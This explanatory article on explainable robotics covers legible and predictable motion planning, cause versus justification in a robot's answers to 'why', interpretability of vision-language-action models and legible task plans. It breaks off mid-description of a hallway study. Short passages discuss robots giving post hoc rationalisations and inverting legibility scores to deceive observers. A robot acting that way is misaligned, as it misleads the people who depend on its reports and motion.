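# How robots make their actions understandable: legible motion, why and why-not answers, stated uncertainty and decision logs

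## What does it mean for a robot to give reasons for its actions?

Explainable robotics is the study of how robots can make their behaviour understandable to the people around them. A robot can do this by moving and signalling in ways that show what it is about to do, or by answering when someone asks why it did something. Sakai and Nagai (2021) give an example in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*. A person asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Perhaps someone drank the last cold one and the robot plans to add ice to a warm one, but to the person it seems to be going the wrong way.

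A simpler example is a hospital robot that can take either of two corridors to deliver supplies to a ward. Corridor A takes 60 seconds when clear, and a blockage adds 120 seconds. Corridor B always takes 90 seconds. The robot estimates a 40% chance that A is blocked. It takes B, and a nurse asks why.

### How a robot decides

The robot's goal is the state it has to bring about, which here is having supplies on the ward. Its beliefs are its stored estimates of the world, here a map and the 40% estimate. "Belief" is a technical term and implies nothing about an inner life. A cost is a number that the robot tries to keep low. In the hospital, the cost is time in seconds, but elsewhere it might be energy or the risk of a collision. A plan is a sequence of actions that should reach the goal, while a policy is a programmed or learned rule for choosing the next action from what the robot observes.

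People who work with autonomous robots mostly give them goals instead of motor commands, so the robots have to work out the steps themselves. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) argues that this makes comprehensible plans necessary, because steps that people cannot understand add to their mental load and may put them at risk.

Many robots choose their actions with a planner, a program that lists the options, scores each one and picks the one with the best score. An engineer can read the 40%, change it to 5% and run the choice again. The 40% may itself come from a learned camera system that is harder to read, but the options and their scores exist as separate items in the planner, so an answer to the nurse can refer to them.

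A vision-language-action model, by contrast, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the typical system into three modules. The first turns the camera image, and usually the robot's own joint positions, into lists of numbers. The second, which it calls the brain, combines these with the instruction. In most recent systems, this module is a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the internet. The third produces the movement. Some models divide each movement into bins and choose a bin as a language model chooses its next word. Others start from random noise and refine it over several passes into a smooth path.

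If such a model drove the hospital robot, it would not need to contain a separate entry for the length of corridor A or a figure of 40%. The network might hold something equivalent, spread over millions of numbers, and an engineer would have to find it. A press report, DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), describes a recent model in which the decision had no single location. When the model's developers intervened on different layers of the network, the early ones (layers 0 to 10) had the most influence on the predicted movement, and geometry, the look of the image and the wording of the instruction each had their strongest effect at a different depth.

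*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) points out that finding a piece of information inside a network does not show that the network uses it to decide. The direct test is to alter the network's inner state and watch what the robot does, which is laborious. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that tools developed for language models carry over badly, because the output is a movement instead of readable words and each check requires running the robot, or a simulation of it, through the task again. The role of the instruction is also uncertain. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), success rates across differently worded commands look promising, but it remains unclear how much the models' movements depend on the words.

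Some developers have the model write down what it will do before it moves. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on a robot model, describes a mode in which the model breaks an instruction such as sorting clothes into short written steps (such as "move gripper to the left") and then turns each step into motion. The robot got further in multi-step tasks with this mode on, which suggests that the written steps contribute to its performance. The report also says, based on qualitative evidence, that the mode makes the robot easier to interpret. Neither result establishes that a particular sentence was the reason for a particular movement.

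### Cause, justification, description, rationalisation

The nurse's "why?" could draw any of four answers, and all of them would sound like reasons.

| Answer to the nurse | What kind of answer it is | What it has to get right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I put the chance of a blockage in A at 40%, and that tipped the choice to B." | A cause of the action | With a different estimate, the robot would have gone the other way |
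| "B was the right corridor. It always takes 90 seconds, so the ward knows when to expect me." | A justification | The choice was good by some standard the ward accepts |
| "I am taking corridor B to the ward." | A description | The robot is in fact doing this |
| "I took B to keep noise away from the rooms along A." (Noise played no part in the choice.) | A post hoc rationalisation | Nothing, except that it sounds plausible |

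The best-known source for these distinctions is *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; journal publication 2019), a survey of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. On the most common account of causation in the survey, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Miller recommends a formal version by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It requires that the cause and the effect both occurred, that the effect would not have occurred with some other value for the cause, and that the cause contains nothing irrelevant. The 40% meets these conditions, because if it were zero, corridor A would take 60 seconds and B would take 90, so the robot would choose A. Wheel noise fails the second condition, because a robot that compares only travel times will take B however loud its wheels are.

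A justification, in the sense that Miller adopts, explains why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how the system reached it. A causal answer can be accurate even when the choice was poor, as might happen if a dirty sensor produced the 40%. Corridor B might also have been the best choice for reasons that the robot didn't include in its comparison. A nurse deciding whether to complain needs the justification, but the cause is more useful to her for predicting what the robot will do tomorrow.

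People confuse descriptions with explanations, perhaps because descriptions are easier to produce. *Explainable Planning* (2017) distinguishes helping a person make sense of a plan from explaining why the planner chose it. A screen that lists every turn on the way to the ward describes the route but doesn't explain why the planner chose it. Even so, descriptions matter more for robots than for people. Sakai and Nagai observe that humans rarely have to ask each other "what are you doing?" because they share a type of body and a background, which they don't share with robots.

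Rationalisation is the dangerous one, because the listener can't tell it from the real reason. Miller allows that when an explanation is meant to build trust, persuading the person that the decision was correct could sometimes matter more than giving the true cause. That seems a mistake in the hospital, because a nurse who believes the story about noise will wrongly expect the robot to use A during the day, when noise matters less. A robot can also give false reasons without anyone intending it. Miller proposes that a system should keep a simplified model of its own decision making, purely for use in explanations, and concedes that the model may be only an approximation. Wherever the model differs from the process that drives the wheels, the robot will give reasons it didn't act on.

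A robot's stated reason is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action, but researchers have often not asked whether it does. In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) reviewed eight studies of people and robots and found that none had examined the robot's internal reasoning. Their scoring was coarse, in that any study with a human evaluation got credit for checking plausibility, but this doesn't affect the finding that none of the eight examined internal reasoning.

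People explain deliberate acts by reasons, meaning what the actor believed and wanted, and accidents by causes. If the robot stops because a wheel has jammed, "the wheel jammed" is a complete explanation, and talking about the robot's goals would mislead. The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, whose work Miller reviews, compared "the key is in the house" with "she thinks the key is in the house." Both can give the same reason for going back in, but the first also asserts that the key is there. Similarly, a robot that says "because corridor A is blocked" presents as fact something it judged less likely than not.

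### What people expect when they ask why

Miller draws three findings from this literature that bear on the nurse. The first is that explanations are contrastive. People usually ask why something happened rather than something else they had expected. This is called a contrastive question, and the expected alternative is called the foil. Speakers often leave the foil out, as in Miller's example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

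The nurse's question has the same gap. She may mean "why B rather than A?", "why B today, when you took A yesterday?", or "why did you take B when the other robot took A?" The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber separate these types of contrast, and each needs different facts. The first needs a comparison of two corridors, the second of two days, and the third of two robots. A foil also makes the question easier for the robot to answer. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller argues that the answer need only cite a difference between what happened and the foil, not every cause. The map, the charged battery and the open ward door all contributed to the trip down B, but the robot can leave them out when explaining why it didn't take A, because they would have served for A too.

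Miller writes that people request only contrastive explanations. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They hold that people sometimes ask for the full chain of events out of curiosity, and ask for contrasts when something unexpected has happened. The dispute may not matter much for robots, since a nurse who stops to question a delivery cart has most likely seen it do something she did not expect.

Explanations are also selective. Miller cites a short story about a fatal car accident that psychologists have used in experiments. A diagram of the accident's causes contains more than 20 events and 30 causal links, but people asked to explain the accident mention only a handful. They favour abnormal causes. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, they say faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the air, which was just as necessary but is present at every launch. Probabilities also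 persuade people less than causes do, and a statistical generalisation leaves them unsatisfied unless a cause explains it. "There was a 40% chance of a blockage" is therefore an unsatisfying answer, even though it includes the estimate that made the difference to the robot's decision, because the nurse will want to know what blocks the corridor.

The third finding is that explanations are social. They pass knowledge from one person to another, and the speaker fits them to what the listener already knows. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some believed that their partner already knew about George's character, and others that their partner knew about the fight. Both groups tended to give the information they thought their partner lacked. A robot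 that did the same would give different answers to a nurse who has never seen corridor A blocked and a nurse who has just walked through it and found it clear.

This research is often used in robotics, but how far it applies to robots is less certain than that use suggests. Miller surveyed over 250 publications and presented a selection that he judged current and relevant. Most of the experiments concern people explaining human acts or physical events to other people. The case for applying it to robots rests on an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Malle that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect human-like explanations from them. The argument is reasonable, but it is a prediction that the survey's experiments don't test.

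### When the reasons come, and who wants them

A robot can make itself understood before or during an action, or afterwards on request. Before or during the action, it can use motion, lights, a spoken announcement or, as in work that Sakai and Nagai cite, an image of the intended behaviour that it projects into the scene. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that motion should be the main signal, with other cues to help where it stays ambiguous. They give no experiment that compares motion with other cues, but putting motion first makes sense when people are already looking at the robot. Motion is called legible when it lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently.

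Motion can't easily convey the comparison behind a choice. If the hospital robot swings early towards B, people in the hallway learn where it is going but not about the 40%. Someone has to ask about that, and there has to be time for an answer. Sakai and Nagai contrast a disaster response, where a team may have no time for explanations, with a home, where there is usually plenty. Volunteering reasons all the time doesn't solve this. Miller warns that a system that explains every decision will become a distraction as its users learn how it behaves.

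The right moment for an explanation depends on who is asking. The nurse is a teammate whose work depends on the delivery. She needs the one difference that explains why the robot chose corridor B, in time to correct the robot if she knows that corridor A is clear. Good answers should also help her develop calibrated trust, which means relying on the robot when it is likely to be right and overruling it when it is likely to be wrong. A visitor walking along corridor B is a bystander who has perhaps two seconds to decide which side to pass on. The visitor doesn't need the 40% figure, but has to be able to see where the robot will go next and whether it will give way.

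An engineer wants nearly all the details that the nurse should be spared, such as the map, the sensor readings behind the estimate, how the robot scored each option, and the software version. Sakai and Nagai point out that much of what researchers call explainable AI helps experts with debugging and may mean nothing to anyone else. These experts also tend to design the explanations, and Miller doubts that the people who know a decision model best can judge what helps a lay user.

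An investigator comes later still, perhaps weeks after a delivery arrived too late, and has to establish what caused the robot's choice and whether it was justified. By then the corridor has been cleared, and the robot's map and software may have changed. A new answer from the robot would reflect its current state, but the investigator needs the estimate and options it had when it turned into corridor B. Those are available only if something recorded them at the time.

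## How can a robot move so that its goal is clear?

A visitor with two seconds to pick a side of the hallway can't question a robot, so the robot's path has to show where it is going. In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa published a theory of how to plan such a path. Dragan and Srinivasa gave a fuller account in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014). Researchers still use the theory. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), for example, scores robot paths with the same formulas, treating shorter paths as better.

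### Legible and predictable motion

Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the robot's goal infer it from the movement. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely describe how people infer goals from actions and actions from goals. If you see someone pour coffee beans into a grinder, you infer that they want coffee, and if you already know that they want coffee, you expect them to pour beans into the grinder.

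A robot can move as people expect and still leave its goal unclear. When two goals lie close together, a direct path to one is nearly direct for the other as well. Some earlier robotics papers assumed that expected motion is also easy to read, which is true when only one goal could explain the motion. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, as anyone who knows them would expect, but they write more carefully when somebody else has to read the note.

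Suppose the hospital robot is at one end of a hallway, and the doors to corridors A and B are side by side at the far end. A nurse who knows it is going to B expects it to move in a straight line to B's door. A visitor who doesn't know the destination learns little from the first metre of that line. If the robot moves over to B's side early, the visitor can tell sooner where it is going, but the route looks slightly odd to the nurse.

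### A model of the observer

To plan a legible path, the robot must estimate what the visitor will infer from it. Dragan and Srinivasa base this estimate on the principle of rational action, that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. Infants show surprise at inefficient actions, and psychologists have found that the principle extends to robots.

The model expresses efficiency as a cost, C, which is lowest for the path that the observer most expects. C can differ from the cost that the robot minimises. The hospital robot chose corridor B by comparing travel times, but the visitor doesn't know about the 40% chance of a blockage and may expect the shortest path to a door.

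A path slightly longer than necessary wouldn't surprise people, so the model gives each path a probability proportional to exp(−C), where C is the path's cost. Each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the motion so far is proportional to the probability of that motion given the goal, multiplied by how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

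Calculating the probability of the motion given the goal would mean adding up every path that the robot could take from its current position. Dragan and Srinivasa replace this sum with a term for the cheapest path alone, an approximation known as Laplace's method. The result is the goal posterior:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

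| Symbol | Meaning | In the hallway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $G$ | A goal the observer considers possible | The door to A or the door to B |
| $\xi_{S \to Q}$ | The path so far, from the start $S$ to the current position $Q$ | What the visitor has seen |
| $C[\xi_{S \to Q}]$ | The cost of the path so far | 3 for each metre travelled |
| $V_G(Q)$ | The cost of the cheapest path from $Q$ to $G$ | 3 times the distance still to go |
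| $V_G(S)$ | The cost of the cheapest path from the start to $G$ | 12.37 for either door |
| $P(G)$ | The prior, or how likely $G$ seemed before the robot moved | 0.5 for each door |
| $Z$ | The sum of the rest of the expression over all the goals | Makes the two probabilities add up to 1 |

The top of the fraction contains the cost of reaching G by way of what the robot has already done, and the bottom contains the cost of going there directly. A goal becomes less likely the more the observed motion is a detour on the way to it. The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when Z rescales the probabilities. The model therefore ignores how the robot reached its current position, whereas a real visitor might remember a swerve from two seconds earlier.

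Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0), with B's door at (1, 4) and A's at (−1, 4), all in metres. Halfway along the straight path to B, at (0.5, 2), the robot is 2.06 m from B's door and 2.50 m from A's. Multiplying the difference of 0.44 m by 3 per metre gives 1.32. Since exp(1.32) is about 3.7, B is about 3.7 times as likely as A, so its probability is 0.79.

If the robot instead goes through (1, 2), directly in front of B's door, it is then 2 m from that door and 2.83 m from A's, and the probability of B is 0.92. The whole path is 4.24 m long instead of 4.12 m, so a little over 10 cm of extra driving cuts the probability of the wrong door from 21% to 8%.

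These numbers depend on what the robot assumes about the visitor. The penalty of 3 per metre represents how strongly the visitor expects the robot to move efficiently. At 1 per metre, a detour would be less surprising, and the straight path would give B a probability of only 0.61 at the halfway point. If the visitor knows that the robot usually goes to A, the prior for A might be 0.8. The halfway probability of B would then be 0.48 on the straight path, so the visitor would still lean towards A, but 0.75 on the bent one.

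### Scoring a whole path

A path can be clear at one moment and ambiguous at another. The legibility score therefore averages the probability of the true goal over the entire path:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{1}{W} \int_0^T f(t)\, P\left(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)}\right) dt, \qquad W = \int_0^T f(t)\, dt$$

Here $G^*$ is the robot's actual goal, $\xi(t)$ is its position at time $t$, and $f(t)$ is the weight given to that moment. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest $f(t) = T - t$, where $T$ is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily from $T$ to zero. Early moments count for more because almost any path makes the goal obvious by the end, when knowing it is little use to someone trying to get out of the way. Dividing by $W$, the sum of the weights, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

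At constant speed, the straight path to B has a legibility score of about 0.68, and the path through (1, 2) scores about 0.75. The bent path is less predictable, though, because the predictability score is exp(−C), which makes it 71% as probable as the straight path to someone who knows the destination.

### Finding a more legible path

Dragan (2015) explains in her thesis why conveying a goal is a different problem from inferring one. An observer infers a goal by comparing goals and picking the most probable, whereas a robot conveying its goal must compare paths, taking into account every goal the observer might consider. The most probable path to a goal is often a poor choice because it may also suit another goal.

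The robot can't check every possible path, so Dragan and Srinivasa use gradient ascent, which improves one path in small steps. The robot starts with the cheapest path and represents it as a string of points. For each point, it calculates the direction in which a small shift would raise the legibility score fastest. This is the gradient. It moves the points accordingly and repeats the calculation on the new path:

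$$\xi_{i+1} = \xi_i + \frac{1}{\eta}\, M^{-1}\, \nabla\text{Legibility}[\xi_i]$$

The path after i rounds is $\xi_i$. A larger $\eta$ gives smaller steps. The matrix M spreads each change to neighbouring points, so the path bends smoothly.

With two goals, the gradient at a point is proportional to

$$f(t)\; P_B\,(1 - P_B)\,\left(V'_A - V'_B\right)$$

where $P_B$ is the probability of B at that point, and $V'_A$ and $V'_B$ are the directions in which the remaining costs to A and B rise fastest. The last bracket pushes the point to where A would be expensive to reach and B cheap. The product $P_B(1 - P_B)$ is largest when the probability is 0.5, so the push is strongest where the visitor is most uncertain. At (0.5, 2), the probability of B rises almost five times as fast when the robot moves to the right as when it moves forward. Shifting that point 10 cm to the right raises it from 0.79 to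 0.83.

After many rounds, the path bulges away from the wrong goal. Animators call this exaggeration, one of their 12 classic principles. It emerged from maximising the score, and Dragan and Srinivasa didn't program it in. The bulge is larger when the goals are closer together, because the direct path is then more ambiguous. The path may also pass closer to an obstacle than people expect when this helps to distinguish the goals. A hospital would have to decide how close a robot may come to a parked bed to make its goal clear.

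### Why exaggeration needs a limit

Gradient ascent on legibility can exaggerate a robot's path without limit. Dragan and Srinivasa prove this for two goals, with a cost based on the squared speed along the path. However far the path already bulges, pushing it further from the wrong goal still raises the legibility score, so the robot can become arbitrarily unpredictable.

In the hallway, a path through (2, 2) would raise the probability of B at that point from 0.92 to 0.98. But the path would be 5.06 m long and, under the model, only 6% as probable as the straight one. A visitor who sees the robot drive that far to the side may think it is broken or going somewhere else entirely. The formula can't represent this reaction because it divides all the probability among the listed goals.

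Dragan and Srinivasa address this by capping the path's cost, C[ξ] ≤ β. They call the paths within this cap a trust region, where they trust the model of the observer. Once the path reaches the cap, the algorithm removes the part of each step that would increase the cost further. In the hallway, a cap of 13 would allow the path through (1, 2), whose cost is 12.71, but not the one through (2, 2), whose cost is 15.19.

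Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, tested the cap online. They recruited 320 people and kept 297 after excluding incomplete answers and people who failed an attention check. Each participant watched a slow, 28-second video of a simple point moving towards one of two goals, and stopped it when they felt sure which goal it was heading for. Wrong guesses scored zero, and correct ones scored more the earlier they came. Each group saw either the most predictable path or a path with a cap of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320.

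Every cap of 20 or more produced significantly better scores than the predictable path, and a cap of 40 produced the highest average. The size of the cap accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, a fairly large effect. Scores didn't fall significantly at very high caps, although the researchers had expected them to. At those caps, people tended to guess either at the very start or at the end, which suggested that the middle of the path confused them.

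In a follow-up study, 90 people saw the first half of a path, guessed the robot's goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and rated how strongly they believed the robot was going to neither goal. The confidence score counted confident wrong guesses against the path. It was higher for the cap of 40 than for either the predictable path or the cap of 320. (The paper reports a p-value of 0.45 for its pairwise test of confidence, but the test statistic implies about 0.02.) Belief in "neither goal" was clearly lower at 40 than at 320.

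There is therefore good evidence for a cap, although more of it comes from the follow-up than from the main experiment. The value of 40 doesn't carry over to other robots, because it came from one scene with a moving point and depends on the units of the cost function. Anyone who uses the method in a hospital has to find a new cap, which Dragan and Srinivasa list as an unsolved problem.

### When the robot is wrong about the observer

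In a separate online study with 432 participants across two parts, Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether paths with better scores are more legible or predictable to people. The videos showed a point, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human, each reaching for one of two objects that were close together. Each character had one path with a higher legibility score and one with a higher predictability score. HERB's fingers, elbow and timing were the same in both videos, and the human's head was out of view so that viewers couldn't infer the goal from the person's gaze.

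In the part about legibility, participants stopped the video when they knew the goal. The average score was 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for guessing at random times. The difference between legible and predictable paths was statistically significant, but the type of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores (eta squared = .02). The advantage of legible paths was weaker for the human than for the point or HERB. People who saw the human exaggerate usually guessed correctly but took longer, perhaps because they have firm expectations about how humans reach for things.

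In the predictability part, participants drew the path they expected, watched a video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the two matched. The predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on average, again a small effect. Dragan and Srinivasa report that the difference held for the point and the human, but the adjusted p-value they print for the human is 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint for 0.028.

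People expected HERB's supposedly predictable path no more than its legible one. The drawings were a mixture of straight lines and curves that resembled the legible path. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people without technical backgrounds how HERB would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to go around the other object. Another expected HERB to be more careful than a human. A third thought it would move one joint at a time, in two straight segments. A fourth imagined it grasping the bottle from above, and a fifth imagined it pushing against the other object for support.

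So the assumed cost function C, which made a direct reach the most expected one, was wrong for HERB, and no single cost function would have been right for all five people. This is a serious problem for the theory, because both scores depend on C. The legible path still helped people guess HERB's goal, perhaps because moving away from the wrong object makes sense under many expectations. If so, legibility depends less than predictability on an accurate model of the observer, but one experiment with a small effect isn't enough to establish this.

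A robot could learn the cost function from people who demonstrate the motion they expect, although Dragan and Srinivasa note that this is difficult for arms with many joints. People could also get used to how the robot moves. In early tests, this helped with natural-looking motion but had severe limitations, especially when the motion looked less natural.

Some goals would be hard to convey through motion even if the robot had a perfect model of the observer. If the hallway had a third door at (0, 4), between the other two, and all three doors were equally likely at first, the middle door's probability would be only 0.41 halfway along the straight path to it. Moving to either side would lower that probability. At (0.5, 2), it would be 0.35, and B would be the most likely goal. The most legible path to the middle door is the straight one, so the robot would need a light, a sign or a spoken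 announcement to make its goal clearer.

Gradient ascent may also miss the best path, because it stops at a local optimum, where no small change improves the score but a very different path might. Dragan and Srinivasa found that different starting paths often led to different local optima when there were obstacles. Starting from the most efficient path, as they do, doesn't guarantee finding the best one. The method also requires calculating the remaining distance, or whatever other quantity is being minimized, to every goal. This is easy for distances in an empty hallway, but hard for an arm with many joints among obstacles.

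The designer also has to assume which goals people will try to infer from the motion. A visitor may care less about where the robot is going than about which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) examines this distinction in hallways. A robot that helps someone steer has no goal of its own, so *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes motion that shows the robot's estimate of what the user wants and its confidence in that estimate.

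### Adjustable legibility

The original method looks for a single, highly legible path. More recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to refine random noise into a path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) adds a setting that runs from −1 for ambiguous motion, through 0 for predictable motion, to 1 for the most legible motion.

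They first generated curved paths that bulged in different directions and by different amounts. They scored each path with a simpler model of the observer, in which a goal becomes more likely as the robot gets closer to it than to the alternatives, and again gave early moments more weight. Then they ranked the paths and converted the ranks to the scale from −1 to 1. They trained one diffusion model to draw a rough path for any requested setting and a second to turn the rough path into robot actions. A weakness of the ranking is that 0 only marks the middle of the list, so whether people would find that path predictable depends on which curves went into the data.

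In a simulated task with two blocks, the highest setting performed about as well as Legibility Diffuser, a 2024 model that always aims for very legible motion. For one of the targets in the two-dimensional version, they scored 1.96 and 1.97 on a measure of distance from the wrong block, while an ordinary diffusion model scored 1.54. All three reached the correct block every time.

Shi and colleagues suggest that motion at the ambiguous end of the scale could be useful against adversaries. Dragan had already pointed out in her thesis that a robot that can maximise the chance of people guessing its goal correctly can also minimise it, and so deceive them. The rest of the scale is more useful in a hospital, because a robot has no reason to take the longer, clearer path when the hallway is empty.

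Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, have the robot choose between legible and efficient motion by itself. They train a diffusion model on 200 demonstrations of a task and then leave it unchanged. Two small add-on networks steer its output, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. The robot uses the legible style if another possible goal lies inside an imaginary ellipse covering the space between itself and its goal, and the efficient style otherwise.

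The benefit was clearest in a simulated navigation task with two goals. When the goals were easy to confuse, the new system scored 0.64 for keeping away from the wrong goal and 0.47 for efficiency. Legibility Diffuser, which the researchers had to rebuild because the original code wasn't available, scored 0.85 for keeping away but only 0.02 for efficiency. When the goals were easy to tell apart, the new system's efficiency rose to 0.85, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary diffusion model. On a real robot arm, the new system took about five seconds to compute a movement, roughly the same as the model without the add-ons. That might be acceptable for an arm at a table, but it would be too slow for a robot passing people in a hallway.

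Jacquet Crétides and colleagues say that their system, which learns from examples, is unlikely to produce paths more legible than those in its training data. This may be useful, because it limits exaggeration in a similar way to the cost cap, provided that nobody puts absurd paths into the data. But neither diffusion study had people watch the robot and guess its goal. Their scores measure distances and modelled probabilities, and the experience with HERB shows that a model can differ greatly from what people expect.

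### Legible task plans

A robot can also reveal its goal through the order of its actions. If the hospital robot needs a trolley that every ward uses and a box of medicine that only one ward needs, fetching the medicine first reveals its destination sooner. Persiani and Hellström (2026) find such plans with existing software in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. They use PDDL, a standard language for describing which actions a planner can use and what each one requires and changes.

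An existing planner first produces up to 200 different plans for the true goal. For each plan, the program estimates what an observer would infer after each action. It compares the most efficient way to reach each possible goal with the most efficient way that includes the actions seen so far. If the second is nearly as efficient as the first, the goal is likely. The program averages the results over the whole plan, subtracts a penalty for length, and picks the plan with the best total.

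The observer's knowledge may differ from the robot's. In one example, a rescue robot searches a building while a commander follows its position on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that the map doesn't show, so it evaluates its plans as they would look to someone who thinks the floor is clear. It picks a plan that crosses some of the obstacles so that it doesn't seem to be heading for the wrong room. This plan is less efficient than the best alternative, but the commander can tell more easily which room the robot is going to.

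Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard planning problems, with ten versions of each and four possible goals per version. The table gives results for four of the nine problems when the observer sees every action in full. All figures are relative to the shortest plan, so a legibility of 2 means twice as legible by their measure, and a length of 2 means twice as long.

| Problem | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, penalty of 0.01 | Length, penalty of 0.01 |
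| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the block-stacking problem called blocks world, planning without a penalty led to excess, as unlimited exaggeration does. The robot could repeat loops of actions that made its goal clearer, and its plans became about six times as long as necessary. A penalty of 0.01 removed much of the extra length but also much of the gain in legibility, and a penalty of 0.1 removed almost all of both. Persiani and Hellström write that they could always make plans more legible by making them longer, but in their own results for intrusion detection, legibility did not improve when the observer saw everything.

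Hiding parts of the actions from the observer reduced the gain in logistics tasks but increased it in intrusion detection, so a hospital couldn't assume that a setting suited to one kind of task will work for another. Persiani and Hellström tested their plans only against a simulated observer and leave open whether their measure of legibility agrees with human judgement.

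## Does legible motion help people work with robots?

In many experiments on legible motion, people only watch a robot and guess its goal. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people act on their guesses while sharing a task with a real robot.

### Filling tea orders with a robot

Participants worked with a two-armed robot to fill tea orders. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant collected ingredients from bins of the same colour. Each round had four orders. Participants had to work out the robot's goal only for the first and third, because they knew which cup would be left for the second and fourth. The cups for the first order stood far apart, but those for the third stood close together and further from the robot, so it was hard to tell early on which one the robot was reaching for. The researchers used the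 third order as their test.

Eighteen people did the task once with each of three types of motion. The predictable and legible motions came from the methods described in the previous section. The third type, functional motion, only had to reach the cup without a collision. A common planner produced it by trying random arm positions until they formed a collision-free path. This planner gives a different path each time, and the researchers picked the least legible of a small set of paths, so their results probably make functional motion look worse than it usually is.

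Coordination time ran from when the robot started moving until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. Legible motion cut coordination time by 33% compared with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. Coordination took longest with functional motion. In the first order, when the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

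Participants also finished the whole order sooner on average with legible motion, but this difference wasn't significant (p = .27). This may be because some people in the video recordings identified the cup early, then looked back at the robot to check and lost part of the time they had gained. They might stop checking after a week with the robot, but each person completed the test order only once with each type of motion, so we can't tell from this experiment. The researchers also gave every motion the same duration, even though the legible path was longer. At a fixed speed, the robot would take longer to follow that path, which would slightly reduce the time saved.

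Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion. It also did better than predictable motion on a combined score for which program they were fastest with, found easiest and preferred (p < .01). Participants also tended to rate legible motion higher on separate scales such as fluency, trust and capability, but none of these differences was significant. They felt equally safe with both.

### Why the legible motion seemed expected

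Participants tended to say that the legible motion matched their expectations better, although it should have seemed less predictable, especially as they had practised with the predictable motion and seen how a direct reach looked. Some called the legible motion direct or efficient, and some wrongly described the predictable motion as heading for the wrong cup at first. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people rationalised what they saw, so that the motion that was easier to work with came to seem like the one they would have expected.

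They also report that ratings of predictability and legibility correlated at .91. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure includes functional motion, which scored badly on both scales. That alone would produce a high correlation, even if people could tell the other two types of motion apart. The participants' mistaken descriptions are stronger evidence.

To test the explanation, the researchers ran an online study with 16 people who had no task to do. Participants imagined how the robot would move, then watched the predictable and legible motions and chose the one that better matched what they expected. About 70% of the choices went to the predictable motion (p = .0251), as the theory predicts when nobody needs to infer a goal. The p-value is exactly what a one-sided test gives for 22 out of 32, so each person probably chose twice. Eleven out of 16 would not have been significant.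 Besides removing the task, the study replaced the real robot with a video and asked people to imagine the motion beforehand, and either change could have affected their answers. The rationalisation theory is plausible, but this is a small test of it.

People also read intentions into the functional motion, although its shape was largely random. They said the robot was searching for a cup or had tricked them. One person liked this motion best, and a couple of people rated it the most intelligent of the three.

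### Passing a robot in a hallway

A visitor walking towards the hospital robot in a narrow hallway can see which end it is heading for, but also needs to know whether it will pass on their left or right. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis tested what difference knowing this makes in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. They built a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long from room dividers, and 45 people walked up and down it, placing stickers at each end, while a robot came the other way.

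The robot used five controllers in turn. Twenty times a second, each controller simulated 250 possible paths over the next three seconds and scored them for progress and collision risk. Four of the controllers also rewarded paths that made the robot's intention clear, but they differed in what they treated as the intention.

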